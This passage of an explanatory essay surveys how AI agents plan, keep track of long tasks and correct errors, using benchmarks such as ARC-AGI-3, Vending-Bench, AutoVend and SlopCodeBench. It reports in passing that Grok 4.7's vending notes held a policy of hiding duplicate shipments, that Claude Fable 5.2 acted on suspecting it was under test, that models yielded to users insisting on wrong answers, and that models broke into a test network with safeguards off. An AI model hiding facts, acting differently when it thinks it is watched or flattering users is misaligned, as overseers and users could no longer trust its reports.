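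When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra matched the human baseline almost perfectly in one of two setups. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The exact figures may have changed since, because ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

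The two setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, with compaction when the context window fills up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores in the standard setup, from results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard setup | With the adapter |
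|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page. The page does not specify the setup, but its scores for the other models match their scores with the adapter. It also lists 10% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and less than 6% for the latest DeepSeek model, so the ability is far from universal.

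The high scores are strong evidence that the leading models can put steps in the right order. To get one, a model has to explore, understand the game, identify the goal and plan, and failing at any of these would waste actions. We can infer little about planning from the low scores, because a model that never works out the goal cannot plan to reach it. The games are new to the model, so it cannot be replaying solutions from training, as Bhatia's model was. Neither setup lets the model run code, so it plans in text.

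The two columns differ mostly because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to rebuild the plan from its notes.

Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". This is compatible with the ceiling that Xu and colleagues found, because a player in these games sees the result of every move and can adjust, whereas the models in the map test had to work out the whole route before giving a single answer.

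ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Real-world planning problems rarely meet any of these conditions.

### Handing the search to a program

The strongest objection to testing models on unaided planning is that they seldom need to plan unaided. A model that can write and run a search program, or call an existing planner, does not need to find every plan itself, just as people do not need to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. A conventional planner can compare millions of possible plans.

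Tests with and without such help mostly support this. The Sokoban figures in the table come from earlier work, as reported by Monti and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Without help | With help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban puzzles | o1-preview | 10–12% | about 43% | An external planner |
| Questions about a database | GPT-4o | 58% | 74% | FLARE's simulated paths |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% | 95% | A program of the game's rules |

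The last row comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Their harness, Schema, has the model write a program that expresses its hypothesis about how a game works. The harness checks the program's predictions against the game so far, and the model revises the program when they don't match. It then searches for a plan inside the program, where wrong moves don't affect the real game.

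The program accounts for only part of the improvement, since retained reasoning and compaction had already raised the same model's score to 38% in OpenAI's own test. Zeng and colleagues also raised Schema's score by rerunning any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and keeping the better result. The remaining gain, from 38% to 95%, is so large that reruns alone probably don't explain it. Two months later Astra did as well on a different set of games without running code, so the newest models need this help much less.

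When models can run code, they often build such tools unprompted. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, then three more to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare those predictions with what happened on the screen.

That fourth program guards against the main weakness of planners, which is that they solve whatever problem they are given, even if the description is wrong. Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe each corridor in a formal planning language and pass the description to a planner. Accuracy improved only modestly. Just 7 of 320 attempts had grammar errors, but many described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner returned a correct plan for the wrong corridor.

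### Tasks that no planner can take over

Wang and colleagues say that methods such as FLARE require a way to simulate where an action leads and to judge whether the outcome is good. Many parts of ordinary work meet this requirement. Conference organisers can give a scheduling program a list of tasks with their lengths, costs and dependencies, and it will always schedule the venue booking before the caterer's. Delivery routes and factory schedules are similar.

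Other parts of the same conference do not meet the requirement. Suppose the society wants two rival scientists as its main speakers, and each may refuse if the other accepts first. The order of the invitations matters, but no program can work out the best order unless someone can predict how the two will react. The model can guess their reactions, and a planner can calculate the best order from that guess, but the plan's quality then depends almost entirely on the guess. Negotiations, hiring and product launches also involve people whose reactions are uncertain.

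Sometimes a goal is too vague to plan for. A planner cannot search for a sequence of experiments that leads to "an important discovery", because it has no test for whether it has made one. A research team can give it a narrower goal, such as measuring twenty samples before a machine shuts down for repairs, but then the team has done the difficult part by choosing the goal.

Tasks where mistakes are serious or permanent are also difficult. Schema and Astra corrected their programs by making moves and watching what happened, and a wasted move only lowered the score. A doctor choosing the order of treatments for a patient with an unclear illness can't experiment this way, since the first drug may rule out the second or hide the symptom that would have identified the disease. A planner can still help by listing which treatments conflict, but someone has to judge what each one is likely to do.

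Ordering steps may not be the usual problem for agents on long tasks. In OdysseyArena, which tests agents in unfamiliar environments, few of the failures came from an inability to plan.

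## Do models keep sight of the whole during long work?

An agent can put its steps in a sensible order and still fail hours later because it has forgotten a constraint or lost track of what it has already done. In practice, a large context window solves only part of this problem, even when the whole record of the job fits in it.

### Text, steps and memory

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks. They argue that researchers often confuse three properties. How much text a model can take in at once is a property of the model. How many actions a job requires is a property of the task. Whether information from one step or session is still available in a later one is a property of the whole system, including the harness.

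Organising the river ecology conference requires a large context window, many steps of work, and memory that lasts between sessions. Finding every past speaker on salmon in 900 pages of old programmes takes a large window but only one step. Emailing 300 people one at a time about their hotel rooms takes hundreds of steps, but each email needs only a few lines of information. Avoiding the caterer who arrived late last year requires memory of an earlier session, which even a model with an enormous window lacks if nothing is saved between sessions.

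Even when a whole text fits into the context window, models do not use all of it equally well. Chen and colleagues report that models use information near the beginning or end of a long text more reliably than information in between. Small lapses add up when an answer depends on passages scattered through the text. If a model picks up each relevant passage 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will pick up all of them about 60% of the time when there are ten and about 36% when there are twenty.

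Overview also means noticing that a passage matters when nobody has asked about it. If a sponsor proposes a gala dinner without mentioning the budget or the speakers' flights, a model might agree to it even though it could say correctly, if asked, how much money was left. A test that asks a model to find a fact in a long document therefore measures only part of overview.

The likely failure depends on where the information is. The model may make poor use of text inside its context window. Long jobs eventually outgrow the window, however large it is, and the harness then has to drop or shorten part of the record, which loses details. Memories stored between jobs go out of date or interfere with one another. A larger window postpones the shortening but does not fix the other two problems.

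### Running a simulated business

The best-known trials of long work have an agent run a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the first version, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model assumed that its orders had arrived before they had, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then lost track of its goal, which was to make money. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and complained by email about "unauthorized" fees when the charges continued.

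The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is longer and harder. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email and moves stock from storage to the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens.

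Current models no longer collapse in this way. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year. But models still lose details. Andon Labs notes that they misremember prices all the time, so it does not count every false price in an email to a supplier as a lie.

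According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Astra made about a quarter of that. The gap is weak evidence that Astra lost sight of the whole, because profit also depends on haggling and on finding cheap suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, and forgetting does not seem to have been the reason. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model suspected it was being tested and recalled details from the paper about the test. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts.

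The same caution applies to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial with real money in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales between them but lost about $203 each. Few new businesses would turn a profit within four days, and these figures don't show that any model forgot a goal or constraint.

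*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger simulation, shows more clearly what agents lose sight of. It puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. The machines share one warehouse. Orders take three days to arrive there, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan, so the agent has to keep track of the stock in the machines, in the warehouse and on the way. It has a notebook that is kept when its context is compacted.

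Shi and colleagues compared five models with a simple program that sets its stock targets from the last 30 days of sales. The program ended with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs, averaging 309,000. The other four models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their twelve runs beat the program. Part of the program's advantage is that it recalculates everything from the records each time, so it always counts the orders still on the way.

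Every run ended with more money than it started with, so none of the models lost sight of the goal, but some lost track of the state of the business. Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 repeatedly left machines empty while the products for them sat in the warehouse. Over about a month, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times. It ordered 80 more units of one product that had not sold at all in that time, although the warehouse already held 2,158.

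GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines, when the warehouse had only three units left. After the system rejected the requests, the model sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way.

Shi and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how common such failures are. Growth slowed between the early and late months in 13 of the 15 runs, but weather, holidays and the stock on hand also changed. All the runs took place in one simulated world, and neither Astra nor Fable was among the models.

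### Extending the same program over many rounds

A programmer who adds a feature has to understand how the existing program fits together, and every shortcut makes the next addition harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents extend their own code. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight rounds, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later rounds, it has to make the tool handle more programming languages, search for patterns in the structure of the code and fix what it finds. An agent that built the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

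Only the code folder carries over between rounds, not the agent's earlier conversation, so the agent has to work out from the code what it did before and why. It could leave notes in the folder, but the standard instructions do not call for any.

None of the 15 models got through any problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of rounds. It passed the tests of the main features in 66.8% of rounds, so hidden tests of unusual cases account for much of the low figure. Failures on tests carried over from earlier rounds are a better sign that a model has lost sight of the whole. In 26 of the 55 rounds where GPT-5.5 passed every new test, the program still failed an earlier one, because the model had either broken something that used to work or never repaired an old mistake.

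Across the models, the share of rounds that passed the tests of the main features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Harder features in the later rounds may explain some of this decline. No human programmers attempted the same problems, so it is unclear how much their pass rate would have fallen.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the programs became harder to maintain. They give each function a weight:

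weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

"Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and five functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones weigh 4 × √25 = 20 each, so the total is 300. Erosion is then 200 ÷ 300, or 67%.

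The agents' programs averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 Python projects by human programmers. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. In one eight-round problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Each addition was a reasonable way to get the next feature working, but the model never reorganised the whole.

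Better instructions helped with tidiness but not with correctness. The table shows GPT-5.5's results under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Rounds that passed every test | Erosion | Redundant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Avoid a list of bad habits | 9.2% | 21% | 21% |
| Write a plan first | 8.2% | 29% | 25% |

Tidier code passed fewer tests, which makes it doubtful that messy code caused most of the failures in later rounds, although the benefits of tidiness might take more than eight rounds to appear. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are older than Astra and the Fable models.

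### Two findings about security agents

In December 2026, two reports on AI agents that attack computer networks seemed to contradict each other. The first concerns penetration tests, which are authorized attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies. They found that agents handle single stages of a test well but often lose track of what they have learned when they move from one stage to the next. The agents rely on outdated information or attach information to the wrong part of the network. On one benchmark, agents completed the whole process 31% of the time.

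The second report came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks to test models. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has strong security and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, and the median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An agent that regularly lost track of its work would probably not have succeeded every time.

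The age of the models probably explains much of the difference. The review covers studies from 2025 and 2026, so few if any could have tested a model as recent as Astra. AISI's own results support this explanation, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network. Astra may also be better at security work, so the improvement does not necessarily come from better overview. Not all older agents failed. The review mentions Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best system it was compared with did so in 3.

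The conditions of AISI's test also made it easier for Astra to keep track of the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave Astra a head start. According to the review, most failed attempts to move between machines happened because Astra's picture of the network was outdated. With no defenders responding, less of what Astra learned would have gone out of date. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such work, so a refusal could not end a run early.

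The two reports also measure different things, since the review describes lapses during the work and AISI's headline result records whether a run succeeded. An agent could forget something, discover the problem an hour later and still finish. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time, and some of the extra hours in the slower runs may have been spent repeating work. The results show that the newest models can keep track of enough of a long task to complete it under these conditions, but the models may still have been wrong about parts of the network at times.

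### What notes and summaries recover

A good harness can make up for much of a model's forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harness, rather than the model, often limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning as well as its notes.

A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what will matter. "Venue booked for three days, capacity 300" is a sensible summary of a long exchange with a conference centre. But if the exchange also mentioned that the venue bans outside caterers, the model will miss this when it chooses a caterer two months later. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that general-purpose summaries lose details that later steps need. One remedy is to design summaries around what those steps will probably need. Another is to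 shorten only the finished parts of a job. A third is to save versions of the record, as programmers do with code, so that an agent can go back to an earlier one.

An outside store avoids this loss by keeping the full text and fetching pieces of it when the model needs them, but fetching the right piece is difficult. A search for "gala dinner" may not turn up a note about the speakers' flights, because the two have no words or subject in common. Some systems link related notes so that the model can follow the connection. Others rank notes by how recent, important and relevant they are. Chen and colleagues report that reliability falls as irrelevant sessions accumulate around the useful ones, long before the store is full.

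Notes also preserve bad decisions if the model writes them down. In the vending trials, Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Keeping notes also does not guarantee that a model will apply a lesson later. GLM-5.3-Flash had a notebook when it repeated its mistake after five days, but it may not have written the lesson down or looked it up.

Shared records can spread errors as well as knowledge between agents, and the security review found that agents passed their mistakes on to the agents they worked with. The researchers recommend recording the source, owner and expiry date of each password an agent finds, so that the agent can tell whether the information is still valid. They also warn against letting a model judge whether its own actions worked, because agents often accepted plausible-looking output as proof of success.

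## Do models notice mistakes and leave wrong paths?

An agent that takes plausible-looking output as proof of success has no reason to correct it. Noticing a mistake is only the first of four stages in correcting it, and a model can fail at any of them.

Suppose the conference budget shows $6,000 to spare when the society expected to be close to its limit. *Detecting* the error means suspecting the total. *Locating* it means finding the faulty line, which counts one night of hotel rooms instead of three. *Repairing* it means correcting that line and everything calculated from it. If the corrected budget no longer covers the venue, the society also has to *give up an approach* and find a cheaper venue rather than trim the coffee breaks.

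Most published experiments on these stages used models older or smaller than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results are better evidence of how error correction fails than of how often it fails today.

### Detecting an error

Asking a model to review its own answers without new information can make them less accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

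A review repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If a is the accuracy beforehand, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r.

The review helps only if r ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). GPT-4 began with about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so its review had to be more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. That standard is hard to meet, and GPT-4's first drop was only eight questions out of 200. Llama-2 needed a ratio of only 1.6 and still fell from 62% to 43.5%, so it was very poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

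The wording of the request also mattered. When Huang and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score fell by only half a point.

In another version, the researchers used the official answers to stop the review whenever the model was already right, which makes s zero. GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model could correct some of its errors, but it did not identify which answers needed correcting. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises other work in which leading models could not reliably find mistakes even in very simple cases.

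A model may also correct an error when someone else makes it but overlook the same error in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places. In one version the user's message contained the error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error stood in the model's own answer, and the model continued from there. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

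blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

These models could have corrected many of the errors but often made no attempt to. After writing that 1 + 1 is 3, a model might end its turn, but if a user makes the same error, the message calls for a reply. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to stop once an answer looks complete. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89%.

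Training models to reason had a similar effect. Qwen3-32B, which can work with or without written reasoning, reached the right result after an error in its own answer 4.5% of the time without reasoning, 79% with "Wait" and 89% with reasoning. Other reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui traces this to the training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words that can signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large collections written by reasoning models contains 30 or more.

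Tests with planted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They missed the rest whether the errors were presented as their own or as someone else's, in many cases presumably because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

### Errors that breed errors

An uncorrected mistake stays in the context window, where it can affect later steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this with a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total.

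Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors these answers contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse as the errors increased, so length alone does not explain the decline. A likely reason is that after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a more probable continuation of the text.

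Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate as usual even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they seem to have stayed accurate by ignoring them. This doesn't show that they noticed the errors. An agent halfway through a large program can't ignore its earlier code, because it has to build on it.

### Wrong turns in conversation

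People often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Until the user mentions the melting, the natural answer is 3 hours. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so the right answer is 5 hours, and a model that has already answered 3 has to correct itself.

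The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they got the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they got it all at once. They kept 95% of their score when all the pieces arrived in one message, so splitting the instruction did not make it harder to understand. In conversation, they guessed at missing details, offered full solutions too early and then relied too much on those solutions. They could still do the tasks, since scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled.

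Reasoning training did not help here, as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 got lost about as badly as the other models. Reasoning models wrote replies a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. So a model may easily correct a planted arithmetic error and still keep relying on a wrong assumption about what the user wants.

The problem has shrunk only a little in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that models lost an average of 33% when Laban's team repeated the test in February 2026. On Python programming tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the next. This is weaker evidence, because a patient's follow-up question may be harder than the first.

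Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability, and report that a method aimed at the misunderstanding reduced the losses. The small fall in Laban and Hayashi's best runs fits this view. But we would expect a capable colleague to clear up a misunderstanding, so a model's failure to do so is still a weakness.

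Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's own earlier replies hurt its performance. They replayed nearly 3,000 of these piece-by-piece conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every reply before the last with a bare acknowledgement. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average, so earlier replies seem to cause only part of the trouble. Much of the rest may arise because the instructions were still spread over many messages.

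### Locating the misunderstanding

A few replies can be very harmful even when the average effect is small. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked one reply at a time. In 64% of them, blanking at least one reply improved the result, although most of the replies they tested made no difference when blanked. The 64% figure probably overstates the harm, because on pass-or-fail tasks a failed conversation can only stay failed or improve, and each conversation had about six chances to improve by luck.

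This method works only when someone can score the final answer. In a live conversation, an assistant may know only that the user has rejected its proposal. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method that works back from the rejection to the misreading behind it.

Suppose an assistant has noted that a traveller wants a direct flight for under $400 that leaves before 6 p.m., but the traveller said "not before 6 p.m." The assistant offers the only flight that fits its notes, and the traveller refuses it. Six other flights each conflict with exactly one note. Four leave at 6 p.m. or later, one costs $400 or more and one is not direct. If exactly one note is wrong and the six flights are equally likely to be the right one, the chance that the assistant misread the time is 4 ÷ 6, or about 67%.

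Loci extends this to cases with several misreadings. For each note, it adds up the probabilities of all the options the note rules out. It deletes a note that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user about a doubtful one and keeps the rest. In a controlled test with many errors, it ranked a wrong note first in 74% of failed conversations, versus 63% for the best alternative. In free conversation, it reached the right answer with 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative.

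The method requires a list of everything the user might want, which an airline has but a society deciding on the purpose of its conference does not.

### Repairing an answer when the evidence is there

A model can be given the correct information and still repeat its earlier wrong answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four open models had given without looking anything up, then asked the same questions again and supplied passages that contained the right answer. In one version, the conversation already included the model's wrong answer, stated with confidence. In another, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with supplying the same passages alone.

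| Model | Model's own confident answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Only Nemotron, a small model, was badly misled by its own earlier answer. The other three models almost always followed the passages, so not all language models have this weakness.

Insistence from the user did more damage. Nemotron gave the user's wrong answer in 49% of its replies, while gpt-oss more often declined to answer. Of the 468 questions gpt-oss had got right from the passages alone, it abstained on 34 and agreed with the user on 19. Some of these abstentions may simply be replies that it could not confirm the claim, since the user had asked for confirmation. *Are You Sure?* (2023) had already found that challenging a model's answer lowers its accuracy.

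Pagadala and colleagues also let two of the models search for themselves, which revealed other failures. When the right page was at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of their runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context window worked better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. Nemotron gained less mainly because it often failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it used all 20 permitted rounds and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start.

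### Giving up an approach too late

Agents also need to abandon strategies that aren't working. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent has to turn on every light in a network, but switching one light can change others, and the agent has to work out how. The other environments involve trading shares, running a power grid and installing software packages that conflict.

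Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model overall, turned on all the lights in 44% of its attempts, compared with 82% for people. The leading models had trouble discovering the rules but were almost perfect when the researchers supplied them.

The researchers read through 47 of Gemini's failed runs and classified what went wrong. A run could show more than one problem.

| Problem | Runs, out of 47 |
|---|---|
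| Settled too early on a poor strategy | 38 |
| Gathered useful information but did not use it later | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite negative feedback | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

Most of these runs failed because the agent had stopped testing other explanations. More time did not help much, and success rates levelled off long before the agents ran out of steps.

The harness may have contributed to this finding, because it kept the record of actions and results but discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The finding dates from February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since matched people on ARC-AGI-3, whose games also have hidden rules. The best models have therefore probably overcome much of this weakness, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

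### Giving up an approach too soon

The opposite failure is to abandon a good approach too early. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied the written reasoning of two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult mathematics and science questions.

In one example, QwQ tried 25 lines of thought. The first, 411 tokens long, could have led to the solution, but the model dropped it, wrote another 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess. The underthinking score is the share of a wrong answer's tokens that come after its first sound line of thought. In this example, it is 1 − 411 ÷ 7,681, or 95%.

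On the hardest test, wrong answers were about three times as long as right ones and switched approach about five times as often. Hard problems lead to both switching and errors, so this doesn't prove that switching causes errors. Wang and colleagues also report that more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one sound line of thought. But two other models judged which lines were sound, and in a check they approved about 18% of unsound lines of thought. If such mistakes are independent, an answer with ten unsound lines has an 87% chance of getting at least one approved, so the true figure could be much lower than 70%.

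Better evidence comes from an intervention by Wang and colleagues, who made QwQ less likely to write words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Its accuracy rose without further training, so the model had been giving up some approaches too early. *SmartSwitch* (2025) adds that a model has to be able to leave a dead end, and that the harm comes from switching hastily.

That is why no fixed instruction can fix both failures. Suppose a model has 12 hours for each of two problems. Its initial approach solves the first problem after nine hours but never solves the second, for which the alternative takes five hours. The model must therefore persist for at least nine hours on the first problem and switch within seven on the second, so any single time limit fails on one of them. Telling the model to persist would help with the first problem and hurt with the second, and telling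 it to switch sooner would do the reverse.

A model could solve both if it could detect early whether an approach was making progress, as mathematicians do with the "nose" that Gowers described. It could also run both approaches at once, with up to twice the computation, provided a checker can recognise the solution.

### Feedback, fresh starts and reviewers

Outside feedback helps when it catches mistakes that the model misses. Pixton (2025), in *Large Language Models in Math*, describes a proof in which a model considered the case where n is even and then wrote "Since n/2 is odd", which is false whenever n is a multiple of 4. A reader has to hunt for such a line, and Pixton found that the models of August 2025 were no use for finding errors in papers. A proof assistant would reject the line immediately and show the model where the problem was. A failing test can also reveal an error in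 a program, although it may not show where the error is.

A user's complaint can also prompt a model to fix a mistake, as when Claude Fable 5.2 repaired Mollick's literature course within minutes. But the search-agent study shows that some models will also give up a correct answer when the user is certain but wrong.

A fresh start removes old mistakes from the context window. Laban and Hayashi's results for GPT-4o show how much this can matter.

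| How GPT-4o received the instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93 |
| All the pieces in one message | 91 |
| One piece at a time | 59 |
| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated in every message | 65 |
| One piece at a time, with all the pieces repeated at the end | 77 |

When all the pieces were repeated at the end of the conversation, the model had the same list as when they were sent in one message, but it scored 14 points lower. The difference comes from the old conversation, which was still in the context window. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to start a new conversation with the result.

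That advice has a risk, because if the model has misread "not before 6 p.m.", its summary may carry the same mistake into the new conversation. The user should check the summary first. Morosini and colleagues point out that starting again from nothing also discards what the assistant had understood correctly, and may end in the same failure. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced the spread of errors in their running-total task, while telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

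A more elaborate remedy is to pass one model's output to another agent, so that the reviewer sees any error as someone else's. Tsui suggests this but did not test it. The results for natural errors suggest that changing the speaker alone would help little, since models caught at most 11% of their own errors that way. A reviewer with different training, or one that can open the sources and run the code, might catch more.

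Huang and colleagues tested a discussion between three copies of GPT-3.5, which answered school mathematics problems, read one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds and nine responses in total, the copies were right 83% of the time, compared with 77% for a single answer. They gained from having several attempts, but choosing the most common of nine separate answers worked better and was right 88% of the time.

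## Is the unevenness real, or a product of how it is measured?

Most of the weaknesses described so far are weaknesses only in comparison with people. GPT-6 Astra's score on the picture questions, for example, looks poor because ordinary adults do far better. Without the adults' score, nobody could tell whether the model was bad at the questions or the questions were hard.

### The human yardstick

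Language models' abilities might seem "jagged" only because they differ from ours. Someone who knew only language models would find people oddly uneven, since a person can see at a glance whether two more books will fit on a shelf but usually can't write a sorting program or translate a sentence into Finnish. People also differ from one another, and a brilliant lawyer may be very bad at arithmetic.

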